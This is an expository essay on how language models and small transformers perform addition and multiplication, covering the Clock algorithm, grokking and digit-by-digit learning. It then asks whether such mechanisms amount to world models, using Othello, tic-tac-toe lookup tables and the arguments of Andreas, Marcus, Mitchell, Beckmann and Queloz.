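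Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as part of a larger mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods a model uses at the same time. They still disagree about how neurons in the middle layers combine the two numbers, which neither paper has explained. If these neurons rotate every pair of numbers with the same formula, the model has a general method for the numbers it encodes as a helix. If different neurons handle different groups of pairs, many separate rules together produce the regular helix.

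### Networks trained only on modular addition

Researchers have found cleaner methods in small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. As Kantamneni and Tegmark recount, one group found in 2022 that such networks generalise to new sums when they place the numbers on circles. In 2023, Nanda and others described how these networks add angles.

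A network that represents the angles for $a$ and $b$ can score each possible answer $c$ out of $n$ with

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{n}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of turns a circle makes as the numbers run from 0 to $n$. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.87, so a little noise could reverse their order. If the network adds a second circle with $k = 5$, the right answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

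This is also a kind of vote, since each circle gives high scores to several answers and only the right one gets the maximum score from every circle. But the same formula covers every pair of numbers, whereas a bag of heuristics has separate rules for different groups of problems.

Even these networks do not all learn the same method. Other researchers found that some use a variant called the Pizza algorithm, which first computes waves for half the angle and then converts them. Training on a single task therefore makes a compact method possible but does not determine which one the network learns.

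The comparison suggests that small networks and language models differ largely because of their training. Modular addition is exactly periodic, so a small network can represent numbers on circles without estimating their size. The small networks also train only on addition, so they can reduce their loss only by getting better at it. In ordinary text, sums are rare and involve small numbers more often than large ones, so a few partial rules may remove most of the loss that arithmetic causes.

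Transformers trained only on arithmetic can also learn ordinary addition of longer numbers. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it uses. They then copied it into a larger network, which they trained on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network was also accurate, and it used the copied circuits for both operations. These models write their answers digit by digit, so they don't have to produce the whole sum in one pass, but their success makes it likely that transformers can add.

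### Which digits a network learns first

When language models multiply long numbers, simple rules cover only part of the answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits, using one token per digit. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10% for the middle digits, which is what random guessing would give.

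Deng and colleagues explain this with shortcuts that use only a few digits of the problem. A shortcut's quality is the share of problems in which it still gives the right digit when all the digits it doesn't use are replaced with 0. For example, the last digits of 27 × 38 give 7 × 8 = 56, and the product, 1,026, also ends in 6. Multiplying the last digits always gives the right last digit, so this shortcut has a quality of 1. The middle digits depend on several products and carries, so no shortcut that uses few digits predicts them well. Deng and colleagues argue that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and use more digits only when training requires it.

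The explanation works less well for the first digit. In 93 × 47, the leading digits give 90 × 40 = 3,600, but the product is 4,371. For two numbers in the fifties, both leading digits are 5, yet 45 of the 100 possible products start with 3 and the other 55 start with 2. A model that gets the first digit right more than 95% of the time must therefore use more than the two leading digits. It may estimate the size of the product, as Claude seems to do for sums.

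Deng and colleagues inferred the order of learning mainly from the accuracy of each digit. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, followed that order directly in a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The network wrote its eight-digit answers from right to left. It first learned the last two digits, then the first digit, and later the third digit from the end. It never learned the four digits in between, and it got less than 1% of whole answers right.

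The early success on the first digit is the best evidence for a shortcut. Column multiplication computes this digit last, and it depends on all the earlier carries, so a network that had partly learned the procedure should not get it right while failing on the four digits computed before it. Difficulty with the middle digits alone would be weaker evidence, because those digits combine the most products and a faulty version of the standard procedure could also get them wrong.

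### Learning the procedure from steps that disappear

Bai and colleagues also trained a two-layer network, with four attention heads per layer, to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly. At first, its training texts included written working between the problem and the answer. The researchers removed some of this working after each pass through the data, until only the problems and answers remained. Without this training, even a 12-layer network stayed below 1% accuracy. Bai and colleagues conclude that greater size does not help, but they mention a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after ordinary training, so a large enough increase in size may help.

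To look for the standard procedure, they wrote it in terms of a running total. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. The running total for position $k$ is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous position, and $r_{-1}$ is 0. The answer's digit is the last digit of $\hat c_k$, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 27 × 38, the first total is 7 × 8 = 56, which gives the digit 6 and a carry of 5. The second is 7 × 3 + 2 × 8 + 5 = 42, which gives 2 and a carry of 4. The third is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The answer is 1,026.

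The successful network uses its first layer to collect pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier tokens. Attention heads in the second layer retrieve the products needed for the next digit. A linear probe could read the running total much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. Bai and colleagues also trained a network to make the running total readable by a linear probe, and it learned multiplication without written working. This supports the view that the network that failed did so because it lacked the running total.

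The successful network also encodes the ten possible answer digits with waves of period 2, 5 and 10, as language models do for whole numbers. A network can therefore use a wave-like code and still follow an orderly procedure, so finding such a code is not enough to tell whether a network has a bag of heuristics.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how the problem is laid out. It reports that, with a suitable layout, 321 parameters can hold a multiplication rule that works for numbers of any length. It also calls transformers a "total failure" on multiplication, which is too strong given the network that Bai and colleagues trained. But both results suggest that a failure after ordinary training reflects the method the network found and doesn't show that the network couldn't represent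 a better one.

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic about next-token prediction, concluding that it can lead to a structure that functionally resembles a computation. The model it describes first learned the regularities of language and then became better at arithmetic. Part of the evidence is that, as training went on, a classifier could increasingly separate the correct digit from other tokens in the model's activations. That would also happen in a network whose partial rules were merely becoming better at raising the probability of the right digit.

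### Why written mathematics does not settle the question

As of 2026, leading AI systems can solve mathematical problems far harder than these, but they usually write out long reasoning first and may also use a calculator or run a program. Their results come from a whole sequence of steps, each of which may still be very simple.

Written multiplication of long numbers needs only single-digit products, small additions and careful copying. A model that had memorised the 100 products of two single digits could use this method to multiply numbers of almost any length. It would write out a correct procedure while recalling each of those products from memory.

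Deng and colleagues measured the benefit of shorter steps by training models to multiply directly or with one of four written methods. In one of these, Egyptian multiplication, a person repeatedly doubles one number and adds up some of the results. To calculate 13 × 24, one doubles 24 to get 48, 96 and 192, then adds 24 + 96 + 192 = 312, because 13 = 1 + 4 + 8.

| Method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
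| Direct answer | 1 | 73.12% |
| Standard multiplication | 3 | 86.32% |
| Repeated addition | 3 | 91.31% |
| Lattice method | 5 | 94.41% |
| Egyptian multiplication | 8 | 98.31% |

If errors in the eight steps of the last method are independent, each step must be right about 99.8% of the time. The table doesn't show how the model carries out a step. Either a bag of heuristics or an exact procedure could reach that accuracy on problems this small.

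Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to test what current models such as GPT-5.5 can solve without writing out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). It rates each model by how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This measures how much a model can do without visible working, but it cannot distinguish a general method from a large collection of rules.

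A model may do more than one fixed calculation even when it writes no working. In another experiment by Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately and got 45% right. When the prompt also contained irrelevant text, such as a list of numbers, it got 51% right. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. The extra tokens contained no working, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute before answering.

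## Whether a set of heuristics counts as a world model

Othello-GPT and the language models that add numbers both seem to combine many partial rules. Some researchers count this as evidence against a world model, while others think that enough partial rules can amount to one. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a 2022 survey in which researchers in language processing split almost evenly on the wider question of whether some models trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

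### The sceptical argument

The case against world models often rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
2. Predicting text requires only surface statistics.
3. A model learns no more than its training requires.

It follows that a language model has no world model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject a similar position, which they call deflationary.

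Both sides largely accept that the models are trained only to predict the next token. This is true of the networks trained on Othello games and taxi routes, but not strictly true of chatbots, which developers train further, for example by rewarding useful or correct answers. Beckmann and Queloz also accept the premise, but argue that one can infer little from a training objective about how a model meets it.

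Most of the disagreement is about whether prediction requires only surface statistics. If "surface statistics" means counts of neighbouring tokens, the claim is false for Othello, where such counts predict legal moves poorly. If it means any regularity in text, the claim is true, but a predictor could still have a world model. The argument against world models seems to work only if it switches from one meaning to the other.

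In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) challenges the same premise for ordinary stories. In his example, Janet and Penny go to a store to buy presents for Jack. Janet plans to buy him a top, but Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, continued the story with Penny adding that Jack would get a top and Janet saying she would get him one. The continuation stays on topic and gives the next line to the right speaker, but it makes no sense after Penny's objection. To do better, a predictor has to take into account what Jack owns. Andreas suggests that the only fully reliable way to predict such text may be to infer the situation, work out what could happen next and describe it.

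A sceptic can agree and still doubt that training gets that far, since learning topic and grammar already removes much of the loss. Alaswad and colleagues take a similar position. They call the mismatch between prediction and world modelling "not binary" and accept that language models may approximate a world model in narrow, well-covered domains, but they expect the approximation to be fragile.

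Beckmann and Queloz's best evidence against the remaining premise, that a model learns no more than its training requires, is an effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. It soon memorised every training example but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a change it did not need to answer the training examples correctly.

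However, the networks grokked consistently only when the researchers used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours compact methods over memorised answers. If weight decay counts as part of the training, as a defender of the premise can argue, then the network still learned only what its training required, but this included a general method, which contradicts the premise that surface statistics are enough. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also treats a bias towards low complexity as one of the factors that matter, along with the training tasks and the architecture.

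Other sceptics base their argument on what researchers have found inside networks. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models are more likely to learn bags of heuristics than a model of the world. On this view, the models do learn more than counts of neighbouring words, so the dispute becomes about what qualifies as a world model.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas compares three models of the solar system. One is an orrery, a mechanical model whose planets move when somebody turns a crank.

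| Model | A question it can answer | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Map | How much further from the sun is Saturn than Mercury? | It does not show where the planets will be in three weeks. |
| Orrery | When is the next eclipse? | Its gears fix the orbits, so it cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. |
| Physical simulator | What would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places? | It needs much more computation and a detailed description of the starting point. |

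Even the map differs from a list of stored answers, because a reader can use it to answer many questions nobody wrote down in advance. Andreas therefore treats being a model as a matter of degree, depending on which questions the model can answer and how much work the user must do to get the answers.

Andreas places language models between maps and orreries when they generate ordinary text, and somewhat higher when they can write out intermediate steps or use tools. This helps explain why some edits to a model have limited effects. Experimenters can make a model treat Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, but its representation of Google does not change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to remain consistent.

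In her first essay, Mitchell applies the same scale to the evidence. She compares the geographic information in word embeddings to a map, and a language model's ability to track who does what in a story to an orrery. She knows of little evidence that language models contain detailed causal simulators.

### When a decoded map counts

Some researchers require a world model to be something close to a map. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* defines learning a world model as recovering, in a non-trivial way, the hidden variables that generate the data. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to calling the coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded from Llama-2 a map, arguing that a correlation with space is not a representation of space.

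*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) asks for more than decoding. In its example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $w$ is a real living room, and the world model $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. The network receives a camera image $\alpha(w)$ and computes commands for the motors, $f(\alpha(w))$. If $z(w)$ is an activation on the way from image to commands, the two main conditions amount to

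$$p(z(w)) = \varphi(w) \quad\text{and}\quad f(\alpha(w)) = q(\varphi(w))$$

Here $p$ is a probe that reads the floor plan from the activation, and $q$ is a function that computes the commands from the floor plan alone. The definition also excludes cases where the result follows trivially from the data or the task. For example, if the camera image were already a floor plan, a probe could find the plan in a network that had learned nothing. Barenholtz's results with static word embeddings show why this condition matters for language models.

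### Stable records

Marcus's definition is stricter in a different way. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, a 2025 essay, he defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of a set of things in some part of the world. His examples include databases, the lists of objects and locations in a video game, and the running record an ant keeps of its position as it wanders so that it can walk straight home. Such models can be incomplete, but he thinks they must be trustworthy.

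Marcus argues that language models fail this test because they contradict what they seem to know. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight in chess, but it tried that move in a game a reader sent him. He concludes that it never formed a proper model of the board and the rules.

The example is good evidence that ChatGPT was unreliable, and reliability is part of Marcus's definition. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT had no representation of the board, because a player can know where the pieces are and still apply a rule badly. Marcus also objects that nobody can point to where a language model stores everything it knows about a given person, but this only shows that the model does not store facts the way a database does. He accepts Othello as the one solid result in favour of world models and knows of none for more complicated games, although Karvonen had already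 decoded and edited the board state inside chess networks in 2024.

In a footnote, Marcus considers a rival definition, in which a world model is any function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. He doubts that such functions are enough for general intelligence, but concedes that the definition might cover any kind of model if "state" is read broadly enough.

### Compact laws

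A third standard is whether a model captures a simple law that also works in new situations. Vafa and colleagues applied it to orbits, and MIT's article on their study describes it as a test of whether a system can apply knowledge from one domain to a slightly different one.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) uses a similar standard. She was not impressed by the non-linear probes in the original Othello study but found the later linear ones much more convincing, especially after she and her collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. She accepts that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it to choose moves, but she is still unsure whether the encoding is abstract and efficient. She thinks that if it rests on many local rules, it is closer to Ptolemy's astronomy than to an orrery. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions by placing them on small circles that moved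 along larger ones.

The comparison to Ptolemy's system is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because an astronomer could run that system forward to predict eclipses and the positions of the planets. By Andreas's standard, it ranks close to an orrery. It lacks a simple law that also covers new cases. Mitchell's example of a new case for Othello-GPT is a ten-by-ten board. That test is too hard, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares, and even a conventional program written for the usual board would need changes. Changing the rules on the same board would be a fairer test.

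### A table of every game of tic-tac-toe

A table that covers every possible game is a hard case for all these definitions. It resembles a Blockhead, a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981 that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. Someone could build such a table for a small enough game.

In tic-tac-toe, X and O take turns to fill the squares of a three-by-three board, and the first player with three in a line wins. If the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, the moves "1, 5, 9" put X in two opposite corners and O in the centre. There are 255,168 complete games. Including unfinished games and the empty board, there are 549,946 possible lists of moves, but they lead to only 5,478 different positions.

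One table could map each list of moves to the legal next moves, or to a marker that the game is over. A second table could hold a pointer to the next position for each legal move from each position. A short program could instead store the contents of the nine squares and check the eight possible lines.

| Property | Table of move lists | Table of positions | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | 549,946 entries | 5,478 entries | 9 squares and 8 lines |
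| Always right in legal games | yes | yes | yes |
| One entry or state per position | no | yes | yes |
| Handles boards that no legal game can reach | no | no | yes |
| If diagonals no longer count | needs many new entries | needs many new entries | drops 2 lines |

No test that uses only legal games can distinguish these three devices. The table of move lists would score perfectly on the coherence tests that Vafa and colleagues used for Manhattan, because it accepts the same continuations after "1, 5, 9" and "9, 5, 1", even though it stores the two sequences separately. It can also be used to answer some counterfactual questions, such as what O could have played if X had started in the centre, because it lists those games too.

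A linear probe could also mislead here, as in the lamp example. If a network had one switch for each list of moves, a probe could learn to decode the whole board perfectly, but it could learn random labels equally well and would fail on any list it wasn't trained on. The decodable-map definition therefore needs tests on new cases or controls with random labels.

The table of positions has a world model in the sense used for the earlier cases, although it is still a lookup table. Its current entry represents the state, its pointers are rules for updating the state, and it uses both to predict legal moves. But it does not represent the squares separately, so it cannot evaluate a board that no legal game reaches, such as one with X on 1, 5 and 9 and no O. The program would report a win for X on that board. Only the program meets the standard of a compact law.

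A bag of heuristics can fall anywhere between the tables and the program. One rule might be "if squares 1, 5 and 9 are all full and the last move was 9, the game is over". The rule gives the correct answer for "1, 2, 5, 3, 9", where X has the diagonal, but the wrong one for "1, 5, 2, 3, 9", where O holds the centre. A second rule that checks who played in the centre could correct it. With enough corrections, the rules for this diagonal would amount to the program's own check of that line. The program is a set of eight local checks, so using local rules does not show that a network lacks a world model. It matters more whether the rules are accurate, whether they share one encoding of the board, and how many of them have to change when the game changes.

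### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz turn this idea of degrees into a philosophical account. They start from the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding in language models.

Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts and sometimes updating those facts, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding means replacing memorised cases with a procedure that covers every case, as one network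 did when it learned to add modulo 113.

The levels describe mechanisms, so a single model can have mechanisms at every level and also rely on memorised text and crude shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz call this combination a "motley mix" and compare the model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

One experiment they cite suggests that researchers can partly separate these members. Merullo and others looked for parameters that matter for only a few inputs and removed them. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it had been given.

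The account will not persuade everyone. Bender and Koller's definition ties meaning to something outside language, so under it no amount of internal connection counts as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example of principled understanding also comes from a small network that learned a single task. Their evidence from language models more often shows several methods working in parallel.

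### Reno and San Diego

People's mental maps are not consistent either. In 1978, the psychologists Stevens and Coupe asked people to judge from memory the direction from one city to another. Most thought that Reno, Nevada, is north-east of San Diego, California, but it is north-west. The psychologists' explanation was that people remember which state a city is in and how the states are arranged, so they infer that Reno is east of San Diego because most of Nevada is east of California.

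The people in the experiment clearly know some geography despite their mistakes, so a single distortion, such as an impossible street in the map of Manhattan, does not prove that a network has no map. But the experiment does not show that the network has one. The people seem to have used a rule of thumb about states instead of consulting a map, much as a probe can succeed by using country labels. The result is at least as good evidence that people rely on heuristics as it is that distorted maps are still maps.

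Marcus thinks that language models' errors differ in kind from people's, since no sensible person would believe that dozens of cities lie far out in the Atlantic, where Gurnee and Tegmark's probe put some of them. But the probe computed those locations as a weighted sum of numbers in an activation, and nobody had asked the model whether the cities were in the ocean. The two kinds of error are not comparable, because Stevens and Coupe's participants answered a direct question and could draw on everything they knew.

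A more important difference is how people respond to their mistakes. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that explains more. Someone who sees in an atlas that California's coast slants to the south-east can correct their answer about Reno and avoid the same mistake with other cities. Researchers could test language models for this by correcting one belief and checking whether related answers change. The example of Google and Apple suggests that direct edits to a model often fail this test, but such edits bypass whatever the model does when it reads a correction.

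Mitchell also thinks that people probably mix abstract models with heuristics. She guesses that limited memory, speed and energy force people to form compact models, while a large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules. Grokking fits this idea, since the network learned a compact method when training penalized large parameters.

### What a difference of degree predicts

If world models come in degrees, the useful question is how a network with a compact model would behave differently from one with a large bag of heuristics. In tic-tac-toe, a complete table covers every game, so the difference appears only when somebody changes the rules or asks about an impossible board. Ordinary text is too varied for any table to cover, so a bag of heuristics should fail most often on inputs that are rare in training but follow the usual rules, such as detours in Manhattan or chess pieces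 scattered at random.

Such failures alone do not settle the matter, as the Manhattan network trained on random walks showed. Errors that researchers can predict from a mechanism are better evidence. In tic-tac-toe, a researcher who finds the rule about squares 1, 5 and 9 can predict that "1, 5, 2, 3, 9" may cause an error and "1, 2, 5, 3, 9" will not. If the errors follow that pattern, they probably come from the rule rather than from general unreliability.

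Another sign of heuristics is that irrelevant content affects the answer. A mechanism that follows only logical form should give the same answer for any two arguments with the same form, whatever their subject. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit that processed logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to plausibility could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. This pair is not a clean comparison by itself, because "some" and "all" make the arguments differ in form as well as plausibility.

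Networks should also differ in how many examples they need to learn a changed rule. If diagonals no longer won in tic-tac-toe, a learner that represents the eight winning lines could adjust after seeing one game continue past each completed diagonal. A learner that stores lists of moves would need an example for every list the change affects, and a bag of heuristics would probably need a number in between.

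Feng and colleagues found that language models often represent the facts in a short text correctly even when their answers are wrong. Marcus expects these representations to become unreliable too when texts contain more facts and more complex ones, such as statements about "all" or "some" members of a group. Researchers could test this by running the same kind of probe on longer and more complicated texts.
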